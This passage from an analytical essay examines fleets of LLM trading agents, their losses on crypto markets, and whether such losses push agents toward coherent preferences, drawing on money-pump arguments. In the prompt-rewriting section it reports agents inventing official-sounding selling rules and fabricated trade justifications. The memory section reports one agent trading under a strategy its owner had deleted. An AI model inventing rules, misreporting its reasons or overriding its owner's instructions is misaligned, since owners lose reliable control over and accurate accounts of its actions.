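### A second fleet with mostly play money

DXRG's second fleet, called DXAP, traded perpetual futures on Hyperliquid. These contracts track a coin's price and have no expiry date, and traders can hold them with leverage. At 5 times leverage, $1,000 of a trader's money supports a $5,000 position. If the price moves about 20% against the trader, the trader loses the $1,000 and the exchange closes the position, which is called liquidation.

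Users created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on how DXRG counts them, and about 100 were active at a time. The September paper covers 8 June to 15 August 2026. Most agents traded $10,000 of play money at live prices, but a few users traded small amounts of real money. No user was in profit when DXRG checked on 12 July. By 26 July, the fleet had lost $217,000 at a uniform fee rate, and would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

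Barton and colleagues also compared the agents with 1,961 retail traders from Hyperliquid's leaderboard:

| Period ending 15 August 2026 | AI agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Accounts in profit over the week | 15% | 53% |
| Share of positions betting on a price rise | About 78% | About 60% |

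The 9-point gap in win rates could easily be due to chance. The 41% comes from 353 trades, so its standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points if the trades were independent. But trades made on the same day tend to win or lose together, and according to the September paper, ignoring this makes error ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for it raises the standard error to about 6.5 points. A leaderboard may also favour successful traders. The fleet's losses over seven weeks are more convincing than the comparison.

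The clearest fault in the agents' trading was that they took no account of volatility when choosing leverage. The September paper sorts 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the coin's price had been moving:

| Group | Typical hourly price move | Median leverage | Share liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest | 0.31% | 5× | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5× | 2.2% | −0.34% |
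| Third | 0.70% | 5× | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5× | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5× | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| Wildest | 1.75% | 5× | 4.3% | −0.98% |

A 20% price move is about 13 times the typical daily move in the least volatile group of coins but only a little more than twice that in the most volatile group, where the same leverage is therefore far more dangerous. The agents also tended to take larger positions in the more volatile coins. Only 3.2% of positions ended in liquidation, but these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

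### Protection from other traders

Neither fleet faced the full range of threats in a permissionless market. In DX Terminal Pro, outsiders couldn't trade in the pools during the event, so an ordinary searcher couldn't sandwich an agent's trades. Software outside the model also checked every order against a list of allowed tokens and limits on trade size and slippage. The model couldn't exceed these limits, but they could be loose because owners could set the maximum slippage anywhere from 0.10% to 50%.

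DXAP's play-money trades had no one on the other side, so nobody could profit by exploiting them. They executed at the current price with no slippage, and the agents paid none of the regular funding charges that holders of perpetuals pay each other. DXRG's software liquidated positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would have. The agents would probably have lost more with real money.

DXRG also studied its own products. It had little reason to exaggerate its customers' losses, and in the September paper it retracts three earlier findings that had looked favourable. But in both papers it concludes that the harness, which is the part it builds, matters more than the model. Outsiders can check the first fleet's trades on the blockchain, but for most of DXAP's results they have only DXRG's published totals.

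### Changing the model

Losses can make an agent more consistent only if they change the agent or who gets to trade. The most direct change would be to the model itself, but DXRG kept the model's weights, the prompt template and the order checks fixed for all 21 days of DX Terminal Pro.

An operator can also switch to a better model. To test whether this helps, DXRG took 416 situations from live trading, gave three models the same information the original agent had received in each, and measured how far each model's choice fell short of the best available result. The average shortfalls ranged from 2.633% to 2.644%, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance.

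The models differed much more in how consistently they chose. In a second version of the test, with 280 cases, a model had to pick a coin and bet that it would rise or fall, and could not choose to do nothing. DXRG ran each case three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, while two versions of Qwen3.7 changed theirs in about 90% to 95%. The changes had no measurable effect on results.

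The test could hardly have shown that inconsistency is harmful, because all the models chose about as well as someone picking at random. If a model has no ability to pick winners, repeating one random pick will do no better on average than making a new one each time. Consistency could still matter for a model that has some skill.

The replay also leaves out the fees for reversing a trade. Each case started from the same frozen situation, so a model that chose differently the second time didn't have to close its first position. In live trading, an agent that buys a coin and sells it five minutes later pays two fees, which together would come to about 0.11% at the rate DXRG used for DXAP and about 4.5% in DX Terminal Pro.

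Forcing the models to choose probably made them look less consistent than they were. Many of the roughly 100 contracts may have seemed equally good, and picking a different one each time doesn't show that a model's preferences conflict. Barton and colleagues make a similar point about the owners' instructions, which were often vague enough for several trades to satisfy them.

DXRG has also started training a model on its records. After training on 41,203 decisions, the model's score on an internal test improved from 119 to 96 (lower is better). Nobody outside DXRG has checked this result, and it doesn't show that the model would make money.

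### Rewriting the prompt

DXRG made its best-documented corrections before any owner had risked money. Over about three weeks, it revised the prompt 24 times and tested the changes on simulated fleets and 3,000 replayed situations. These were the largest improvements:

| Problem | Measure | Before | After | Main change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents invented rules for selling | Sales based on an invented rule | 57% | 3% | Past decisions are not precedents, and invented rules are forbidden |
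| Agents fixated on fees | Decisions to wait that were led by fees | 32.5% | Under 10% | The fee appears next to the size of normal price moves |
| Agents sold tokens due for elimination, despite the compensation | Share of ETH invested | 42.9% | 78.0% | The compensation comes before the price fall |

Agents justified sales by citing official-sounding rules that did not exist, such as "Hierarchy rule #2" and "Rule A". Each agent could also see its earlier decisions, so it could mistake a rule it had invented for an instruction and follow it again.

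Small changes in the prompt could have large effects. When DXRG moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first, the share of decisions that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, DXRG added rough targets for how often agents should wait. The models treated the targets as strict rules, and agents on the highest activity setting traded less than those on the middle one.

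The drop in invented rules may not have fully lasted after the launch. The September paper reports that during the live event agents relied on fabricated reasons in 13.3% of trades, a share that fell to 6.1% over three weeks. They also did so in 41% to 54% of decisions to wait. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 3%, which covers only sales. A better prompt can't explain the fall during the event, since the prompt template didn't change.

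The changes may also not all have helped the owners. Getting agents to invest 78.0% of their ETH instead of 42.9% was a success if the owner wanted to be invested, but the median vault later lost half its stake, and an agent that left most of its ETH uninvested would probably have lost less. DXRG was correcting the agents to behave as it had intended, which didn't necessarily make them profitable or coherent.

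### Learning through memory

In DXAP, agents that wrote to memory more often had somewhat worse results (a correlation of −0.20), although an agent could in principle use memory to record its mistakes and read about them before the next trade. The correlation doesn't show that writing to memory caused the worse results, because an agent that is losing money has more to write about. But the logs contain clear examples of memory doing harm. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

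Independent studies from 2026 suggest that learning from trading results is hard even with a better memory system. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) explains this by showing how an agent can credit the wrong cause for a profit. If the agent reads the lesson "buy after a sharp fall" in its memory and buys just before the whole market rises, it credits the lesson, even though almost any purchase that day would have made money.

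The researchers asked a model for several decisions on the same date, some with a lesson and some without it, to separate the lesson's effect from the market's. The credit the usual method would have given a lesson correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the market's performance, but at −0.03 to 0.11 with what the lesson actually changed.

Wu and colleagues then compared four existing methods of learning from experience against the same model without a memory. Across four tests on historical prices, the learning agents had a better risk-adjusted return in seven of the 16 comparisons and a worse one in the other nine. In three of the four tests, all four learning agents did worse than a portfolio that held equal amounts of every asset.

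The researchers' own method uses a lesson's estimated value only after such estimates have correctly predicted later results. It worked well in an artificial test where some lessons were designed to be useful. On real prices, the estimates rarely passed that check, so the method mostly stayed close to the equal portfolio. The researchers acknowledge that this caution, not learning, protected it from larger losses.

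Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different task in *FinEvolveBench*. They had models read Chinese financial news and predict how share prices in 31 industries would respond over the next 10 to 40 trading days. The models received the results only after that period ended. Methods for learning from earlier predictions didn't consistently improve later ones, and sometimes made them worse. The researchers point out that software bugs are easier to learn from, because a failed test shows what went wrong and the same fix often works again.

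Results from live prices are more mixed. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMACE*, ran five models with and without a memory for 30 days in April and May 2026. The agents traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with play money. Tail loss here measures how bad the worst losses were:

| Model | Lessons stored | Change in return from adding memory | Reduction in tail loss |
|---|---|---|---|
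| Grok 4.20 | 12 | +2.91 points | 0.83 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41 | +1.90 points | 0.40 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | −1.32 points | 0.05 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | −1.46 points | 0.13 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 11 | −6.50 points | 0.38 points |

All five models had smaller tail losses with a memory, which is some evidence that they learned to avoid their worst trades. But returns fell for three of the five, and by about 0.9 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4 stored only one lesson all month, yet its tail loss improved more than that of Gemini, which stored 93, so differences of this size could easily be luck.

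The other favourable result is even smaller. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026), a strategy returned 42.7% with a memory and 42.3% without one in an artificial market.

None of these studies tested whether agents learn from being exploited. That kind of learning should be easier than learning from ordinary market losses, at least if the agent notices what happened. A sandwich attack, for example, has a specific cause, and private routing will usually prevent the next one whatever the market does.

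### Moving decisions into code

DXRG tried to reduce liquidations by telling DXAP's models to calculate and state, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the position was liquidated. The models did so in 45% of cases but chose the same position sizes as when they didn't. The positions for which they stated the distance were liquidated more often (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Barton and colleagues suggest that models were more likely to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade, so the calculation itself probably didn't cause the additional liquidations.

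The researchers compared the agents' actual results with what the same positions would have returned if software had closed them after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. The automatic exits would have added 39 basis points per position, or about $20 on a $5,000 position, with an error range of roughly 21 to 57 basis points. About 60% of the benefit came from avoiding liquidations. With 5 times leverage, closing a position after a 2% loss costs 10% of the money behind it, while a liquidation costs all of it.

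The benefit with real money could be larger or smaller. Prices sometimes jump past the 2% limit, and the real exit would then be worse than in the comparison. But Hyperliquid would have liquidated positions earlier than DXRG's software did, which makes an early exit more valuable. Even the best of the 16 exit rules the researchers tried lost about 9.5 basis points per position, although its error range included a small profit.

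Zhao and colleagues provide independent evidence that important limits should be enforced in code. They gave models a written list of trading rules, some of them mandatory, and checked whether each decision complied. The pass rate for mandatory rules ranged from 61% for Qwen3-Max to 89% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models often broke the limit on how much they could hold of one asset because they miscalculated what they would own after the trade. Software can do this calculation reliably and reject any order that would break the limit.

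Code can fail too. In one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new DXAP positions without the exit orders meant to protect them.

Other parts of the harness influence trades without anyone intending it. DXAP's prompt listed the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most traded coins. Agents bought or sold the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was in a similar market position but not on the list. This gap would change if DXRG made the list longer, though it could look like a strong preference to someone who saw only the trades.

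### What owners changed

Owners could correct their agents through settings and written instructions. In DX Terminal Pro, agents on the highest activity setting traded in 16.8% of their turns, compared with 2.8% on the lowest. The trade-size setting changed the typical purchase from about 2% of the available ETH to about 95%.

In DXAP, owners also largely determined leverage. Each step up on the five-step risk setting added about 0.4 to the leverage, and agents closely followed any figure an owner wrote down. Trend-following agents set to the highest trading frequency accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations but only 11% of the positions. Trend-following agents set to lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. Owners who chose the highest frequency could probably have avoided many of these losses by changing that one setting, though they may have differed from other owners in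 other ways.

Owners who gave specific instructions did better in DX Terminal Pro. According to the April paper, those who specified exit conditions or changes to settings were 4.2 times as likely to make a profit as those who just asked the agent to pick winners. The September paper instead compares them with the median owner, which must be a mistake if that means the whole fleet. It would imply that they had a success rate of about 68%, but the highest rate in any group was 41%, among the 87 owners who used the settings and never the chat. In both comparisons, the more careful owners may also have been better at choosing a strategy.

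Some owners push their agents to take more risk. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, who trained a Claude-based agent on his own approach to trading and tested it with play money. The agent kept choosing large, stable companies, so he repeatedly overrode it to make it take more risk. It later gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with 4.5% for the S&P 500 index of American shares, but a month of riskier trading in a rising market shows little about skill. Nesler was correcting the agent to match his own preferences, and a different owner might have made it more cautious.

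### Taking the money out

An owner who can't fix a losing agent can still stop funding it. DXRG gave conflicting accounts of how easy this would be in DX Terminal Pro. On 20 February, DXRG (2026) promised that owners could withdraw their ETH at any time. Six days later, DXRG (2026) claimed that owners had no manual access to their vaults during the experiment. According to the April paper's more precise account, owners could withdraw any ETH that the agent hadn't spent on tokens, pause the agent, or close the vault and have its tokens sold.

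If owners withdrew money from the worst agents first, losses would eliminate those agents much as the old argument about coherence predicts. The 92% figure doesn't show whether this happened, because it combines owners who gave up early with those who took out what was left when the event ended. Neither paper reports whether losses made owners more likely to withdraw. In DXAP, an agent trading play money could lose everything at no cost to its owner, so its owner had even less reason to shut it down.

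Selection also works only if past losses identify the worse agents. In DXAP, chance strongly influenced results. Groups of agents with identical prompts finished about $3,500 apart, and shifting one agent's schedule by 15 minutes turned an $88 loss into a $21 gain. Barton and colleagues ranked agents in two consecutive periods and found almost no correlation between the rankings (0.018). An owner who moved money from losing agents to winning ones would probably have done no better than one who chose at random.

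## Do these losses punish incoherence or incompetence?

Even an owner who could reliably move money from bad agents to good ones might not be selecting for coherence. An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money because it is slow, is badly informed or misplaces a decimal point. Losses support the claim that exploitation makes agents coherent only if a coherent agent would have avoided them.

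### The argument from exploitation

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, makes the case in roughly three steps:

1. If no consistent preferences and probabilities fit an agent's choices, the agent will in some situations follow a "dominated strategy", meaning that another strategy would certainly have left it better off.
2. A powerful agent will not do this in ways that people can see.
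3. To people, its choices will therefore look like those of an agent that maximises expected utility.

The loss doesn't require an exploiter. One of the essay's examples is Alice, who trades fruit:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice ends with three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. She paid four apples per orange and then sold at two, so no fixed exchange rate between the fruits explains her trades.

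The same check would often give the wrong answer on a wallet's history, because tokens are worth what traders expect to get for them later, and those expectations change. Someone who buys a token at $4 because they expect it to reach $6, then sells at $2 after bad news, has the same record as Alice but may be consistent.

New information doesn't justify every reversal, though. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a loss with a coin and a switch. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whichever of the first two prizes the switch selects. Before the toss, someone with these preferences pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move the switch back. The coin gave them new information, but none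 about which prize is better, so they could have foreseen the second payment.

One of the largest kinds of loss on blockchains also doesn't require incoherence. Dutch book arguments often imagine an agent that will buy or sell at a single price. In a footnote to the essay, Yudkowsky warns against doing this in real life, because a better-informed counterparty will choose whichever side is profitable. Passive liquidity providers do almost exactly this, so they lose money to arbitrageurs even if their preferences are consistent.

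### What an exploiter needs

A money pump needs a counterparty who can find the inconsistency in an agent's preferences and offer the right trades in the right order. It also needs an agent that judges each offer separately and doesn't learn from earlier trades or start refusing new ones.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) adds that the agent must know the whole sequence of offers in advance, since losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality. This condition alone excludes most losses in which a bot sees an order, a price or a trap that the trader doesn't.

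An agent that knows which trades it will be offered can often avoid the loss. The agent from the introduction holds token A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. If it looks ahead, it sees that swapping B for C would lead it to swap C for A and end up with A again, three dollars poorer. So it pays a dollar for B, which it still prefers to A at that price, and refuses C.

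Gustafsson's answer is to ask for the money first. The exploiter makes up to three offers and stops when the agent accepts one:

| Offer | What the agent expects if it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| First: keep A for a $1 payment | C | Pays, because it prefers A minus $1 to C |
| Second: swap A for C | B | Accepts C |
| Third: swap A for B | A | Accepts B |

Looking ahead no longer protects the agent. It works backwards from the third offer and concludes that refusing the first would leave it with C. It then pays a dollar for A, which it already had and could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

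It would be difficult to exploit an agent this way on a blockchain. The exploiter would need to know how the agent ranks all three tokens, but a searcher normally sees only the order the agent has submitted. The sequence of trades also has to end, and in a permissionless market an agent left with C can immediately swap it for something else on an AMM, so there is no obvious last trade from which to work backwards.

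None of this refutes Gustafsson, who asks what rationality requires. He argues that rationality can't depend on luck, and so can't depend on whether an agent ever meets an exploiter. He explicitly does not claim that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. His argument could be sound even if no trader ever lost money to a money pump, but the claim about markets is a prediction that holds only if exploiters actually appear.

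### Inconsistent agents that are hard to exploit

An agent could also plan to refuse all offers and stick to that plan. Gustafsson considers several versions of this reply and rejects them. For example, if the agent changes its preferences to match the plan, the original preferences still look irrational. If the plan makes later trades impossible, the agent no longer faces the same decision.

For AI agents, the second version is easy to build. An operator can add a rule to the harness that rejects any order to buy back a token sold in the past day. The model still has circular preferences, but a money pump that needs several trades in a day stops working. Gustafsson would be right that the rule changes the decision problem, but the wallet would still stop losing money, which is what matters for selection.

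Critics of the exploitation argument also question whether it leads to expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions. Their theorem does not address whether agents can be exploited, so defenders need a separate argument that breaking each condition makes an agent exploitable. Gustafsson offers such arguments for all four, although he describes the one for continuity, which concerns very small probabilities, as "almost a money-pump argument".

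Critics most dispute the completeness condition, which requires an agent to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose an owner wants an agent to make money and also to support a certain project, but never says how much profit the support is worth. The agent may have no preference between 1 ETH and 3,000 of the project's tokens. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to one side would make it prefer that side, but if it can't compare the two, it may still have no preference.

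This agent could swap 1 ETH for the tokens and then swap the tokens for 1 ETH minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against its preferences, but together they cost it a dollar. It can avoid the loss by keeping a list of what it has turned down and never accepting anything worse than an item on the list. The list includes the 1 ETH it gave up, so it refuses 1 ETH minus a dollar. This rule never makes the agent act against a preference, and the agent still doesn't maximise expected utility.

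Gustafsson objects that a rational agent should consider only the options it still has, so the ETH it gave up earlier is irrelevant. That may be right about rationality, but it doesn't show that designers of trading agents will avoid such a simple rule. A better reply for the coherence side is that the rule works badly when prices move. If the project's tokens lose half their value, the agent can get only 0.5 ETH for them, and the rule forbids that trade because it is worse than the 1 ETH the agent turned down. The agent therefore has to hold the falling tokens. A practical agent would need exceptions, and some of them would make it exploitable again.

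In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define what it means to be invulnerable to money pumps and to take full advantage of opportunities. They show that behaviour can meet both standards while satisfying none of the usual consistency assumptions, and they need two further conditions to derive consistent preferences. So even in theory, avoiding exploitation isn't enough to make an agent coherent.

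### Competition can protect the inconsistent

More bots looking for mistakes in a market may not lead to more exploitation. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) argues that competition can reduce exploitation. In its model, competing sellers protect consumers with unusual preferences whom a monopolist could have exploited.

The model covers choices over time, so it may not apply directly to circular preferences among tokens, but the same mechanism could work there. If only one seller knows about the agent's preferences among A, B and C, that seller can charge $3 for each circle. A second seller could offer the same circle for $1.50, and a third for less. If each swap costs a seller five cents, competition should bring the price of a circle down to about 15 cents.

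Competition among attackers does not help the victim of a sandwich attack, because the attackers' bids go to builders and validators. An inconsistent agent therefore benefits from competition only when others compete to offer it a better deal, as solvers do.

Even then, the agent keeps losing money. In the earlier solver example, a circle of three swaps cost $358 on $20,000, or about 1.8%. At that rate, the agent would lose half its money after 39 circles. Competition can greatly reduce these losses, but trading costs still put some pressure on the agent to be coherent.

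Selection can also eliminate a group of agents that all make the individually best choice. Suppose that in each round one of two tokens doubles and the other becomes worthless, and that token X doubles 70% of the time. An agent that maximizes its average wealth puts everything in X every round. A fleet of such agents has a 2.8% chance of surviving ten rounds, because they all lose everything the first time X becomes worthless. A large fleet that puts 70% of its money in X and 30% in the other token each round will have about 2.3 times its starting money if X doubles in seven of the ten rounds.

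If the second fleet's agents choose at random, each one looks inconsistent across rounds, but the fleet does well because its agents don't all fail at once. A coherent agent aiming for long-run growth would also split its money. Survival in this example depends on the agents' goals and how similar the agents are. The copies of Qwen3 that rushed into the same memecoin could also fail together, whether or not their preferences were consistent.

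### One test for every loss

To separate incoherence from other causes of loss, we can ask whether a coherent agent with the same information, settings and tools could easily have lost the same money. If so, the loss is not evidence that the market penalises incoherence.

The replacement can hold false beliefs that fit what it has seen, and it can overlook anything the original agent overlooked. But it needs a specified goal, or the test becomes too easy to pass. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up at home with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited an inconsistency if the traveller wanted the trip. Each replacement in the table therefore has the goal that the owner or trader apparently had, which is usually to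 make more money.

| Loss | Would a coherent agent have lost the same? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandwich attack | Yes | The attacker saw or predicted the order |
| Loose default slippage setting | Yes | The replacement inherits the same setting |
| Arbitrage against a liquidity pool | Yes | The pool's price was out of date |
| Depositing in an unprofitable pool | Yes | The provider overestimated its return |
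| Inconsistent prices from several prediction-market traders | Yes | Each trader's own beliefs may be consistent |
| Inconsistent odds offered by one agent | No | The agent accepts a sure loss at its own odds |
| $50.4 million swap on Aave | Probably | The user may have misunderstood the warning |
| jaredfromsubway.eth and the fake tokens | Yes | The bot wrongly assumed its approvals were used up |
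| Searchers that lost to faster rivals | Yes | Consistency doesn't reduce delay |
| Thefts, including those at Bankr | Usually | The attacker used a security flaw or deception |
| Memecoins that fell after the fleet bought them | Yes | The forecasts were wrong |
| Same leverage on calm and volatile coins | Unclear | Owners' instructions strongly influenced leverage |
| Repeated swaps back and forth | Depends | The reason for each reversal matters |
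| Lobstar Wilde's transfer | Yes | The bot got the amount wrong |
| Owockibot's published keys | Probably | It may not have recognised what it was publishing |

Leverage is one of the harder cases to classify. An agent that wanted to limit its risk and knew how volatile each coin was should have used less leverage on the more volatile ones. The DXAP agents did not, which could mean that their attitudes to risk were inconsistent. But they also closely followed any leverage figure their owners wrote down, and a coherent agent would also have followed an instruction to use 5 times leverage. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to look only at positions where the owner let the agent choose the leverage.

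Of these losses, only the one from offering inconsistent odds is clearly due to incoherence. Language models do give incoherent forecasts, but the models in that study never traded, so nobody has recorded the resulting loss. Replay tests of DXRG's models similarly found inconsistent choices but no measurable cost.

Even if a coherent agent could have suffered the same loss, the agent that lost may still be incoherent. An agent with circular preferences can fall victim to a sandwich attack like any other trader, but the attack gives it no reason to fix those preferences, because fixing them wouldn't prevent the next attack.

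Clear examples of money pumps are hard to find even among people. The forum question *Real-world examples of money-pumping?* notes that people's preferences are sometimes demonstrably circular, but reports no clear case of someone being pumped for money. This is partly because someone who gets a small or fleeting benefit from each trade, such as novelty, would look money-pumped to an outsider even if their behaviour were consistent.

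Researchers may have more success with losses that have no exploiter. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays more per life on one programme than he refuses to pay on another, he could save more lives by moving money between them. The same check works for trading costs. Suppose an agent pays $5 to avoid an expected loss of $2 on one order, but refuses to pay $1 to avoid an expected loss of $4 on another:

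| Policy | Protection | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the first order only | $5 | $4 | $9 |
| Protects the second order only | $1 | $2 | $3 |

If the agent knew all four numbers, its choices conflict and lose it $6. This can happen without anyone planning an attack. But to tell whether the choices conflict, the researcher needs the agent's own estimates, because an agent that misjudged the risks may have behaved consistently.

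### Thirty swaps at a 2.3% fee

Churning, or trading back and forth too often, is the most likely way for an incoherent agent to lose a lot of money without an adversary. Suppose an agent keeps swapping its whole balance between ETH and a token whose price in ETH doesn't change. After *n* swaps, it has this share of its money left:

(1 − fee)ⁿ

| Fee per swap | Left after 30 swaps | Swaps needed to lose half |
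|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in DX Terminal Pro | 49.8% | 30 |
| 0.30% | 91.4% | 231 |
| 0.055%, about the rate in DXAP | 98.4% | About 1,260 |

Agents on the highest activity setting in DX Terminal Pro made about 48 trades a day. An agent that moved its whole balance each time would lose half of it to trading costs in about 15 hours, or 30 trades. If each trade used 2% of the balance, 30 trades would cost about 1.4% of it. Churning probably doesn't explain the fleet's median loss, but it could explain much of the loss in some vaults.

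These 30 swaps don't show whether the agent was incoherent. If each swap followed relevant news and the agent expected to gain more than the fee, it may just have been a bad forecaster. If an irrelevant remark in the prompt changed its forecast each time, a coherent agent with the same information would have kept its position. An agent that misread the fee as 0.023% had a false belief, and showing it the correct fee might stop the repeated swaps. The owner may also want the trading volume because an exchange has promised rewards for it.

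A circle of strict preferences can't explain swaps back and forth between two tokens. Under Gustafsson's definition of strict preference, an agent can't prefer X to Y and Y to X at the same time, so a circle needs at least three options. With two tokens, something must have changed between the swaps, even if it was only which token the agent held. Indifference can't explain the swaps either, because an indifferent agent that wants money would not pay 2.3% to switch.

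Whether a swap is reasonable also depends on what the agent expects to do afterwards. To justify a single swap, it has to expect the new token to gain at least 2.4% against the old one, or 4.8% if it will swap back and pay the fee twice. An agent that expects a 3% gain over a week and plans to hold is therefore reasonable to make the first swap. But if it sells an hour later every time, it is repeatedly wrong about its own behaviour.

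An earlier version of Laibson and Yariv's paper (Yariv and Laibson 2004) covers this situation. It finds that when trading has costs, a series of trades that leaves someone strictly worse off is plausible only if that person has inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. A coherent agent could mispredict its own behaviour a few times. But an agent that can read its own trading log and still expects to hold after 15 quick reversals is ignoring strong evidence, so its probabilities are incoherent unless it has a good reason to think this time is different.

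A researcher with access to an agent's forecasts could also check whether they move too much. A coherent forecaster can't expect its own probability to change in a known direction, because it should then have changed it already. Its successive changes are therefore uncorrelated in its own expectation, and their squares add up to a fixed average. For a yes-or-no event with a starting probability *p*, followed until the result is known:

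expected sum of squared changes = *p* × (1 − *p*)

If a forecast starts at 50%, the sum of its squared changes should average 0.25. Thirty moves between 40% and 60% add 30 × 0.2², or 1.2, almost five times as much. One such path could be bad luck, so the researcher would need to average over many events. Even then, a coherent agent could fail the check if it badly misjudged how much each piece of news matters.

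Replaying the agent's decisions would give a more direct answer. The researcher could freeze the market data and change only what the agent holds. If it trades ETH for the token when it holds ETH, and the token for ETH when it holds the token, no price forecast can explain both choices. The researcher would have to run each version several times, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. If the agent consistently switched despite the fee, that would be good evidence that incoherence had caused some of the losses.

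### Lobstar Wilde and Owockibot

Two agents lost money in ways that had little to do with their preferences. One was Lobstar Wilde, the bot that in February 2026 sent away its whole token holding instead of a small tip. Accounts value the transfer at about $250,000 or about $441,000.

Both amounts describe the same transfer, so the most likely explanation is that they use token prices from different times. The second amount implies a price 76% higher than the first. Neither amount is an estimate of what the recipient could have got by selling. If the tokens had a quoted value of $250,000 and the only buyer was a constant-product pool with $250,000 on each side, selling them all at once would have raised $125,000 before fees. A report of the loss should therefore give the number of tokens and the time of the price, and ideally an estimate of what the tokens would have sold for.

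This mistake doesn't suggest inconsistent preferences. The bot's goal was to give away a little and keep the rest, and a coherent agent with the same wrong figure for the amount would have made the same transfer. The loss also didn't depend on anyone finding a contradiction in the bot's choices. A limit on the size of each payment would have prevented most of it without making the bot more coherent.

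The other agent, Owockibot, published its own keys, which would let anyone who saw them spend its money. A coherent agent that didn't recognise the text as a key, or didn't realise others could read it, could have done the same.

The classification is less certain if Owockibot had all the relevant facts. If its instructions identified the key, it knew its posts were public, and it wanted to keep its money, then publishing the key would conflict with its own beliefs and goals. But this would still be a failure to put facts together at the right moment, which is closer to incompetence than to circular preferences. The best protection is to keep the key in separate software that signs approved transactions and never shows the key to the model.

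### Can trading make people more consistent?

The best evidence for the coherence side comes from people. In field experiments published in 2003, the economist John List found that sports-card traders with more market experience showed much less of the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more just because one owns it. A further experiment led him to conclude that experience itself caused much of the difference, so it didn't arise only because more consistent people chose to trade more.

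This supports the idea that markets can reduce an inconsistency, but the pressure probably didn't come from a money pump. People with a strong endowment effect turn down trades, so someone who prefers whichever item they were given, a mug or a chocolate bar, is hard to draw into a cycle of losing trades. They lose by missing good exchanges, and they may learn from seeing other people profit from such exchanges.

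AI agents may not learn in the same way, since a model with fixed weights can retain experience only through its memory or its harness, and the evidence on trading memory is mixed. Researchers could test them with a version of List's experiment, giving each agent one of two equally valuable tokens at random and offering a free swap. If the agents choose consistently, the share that ends up with each token should not depend on which one they started with. The researchers could repeat the offer after a month of trading in which only some agents keep a memory and the operator keeps the prompts and order checks unchanged. If the effect of the starting token shrank only among the agents with a memory, their own trading experience would be the likely cause.
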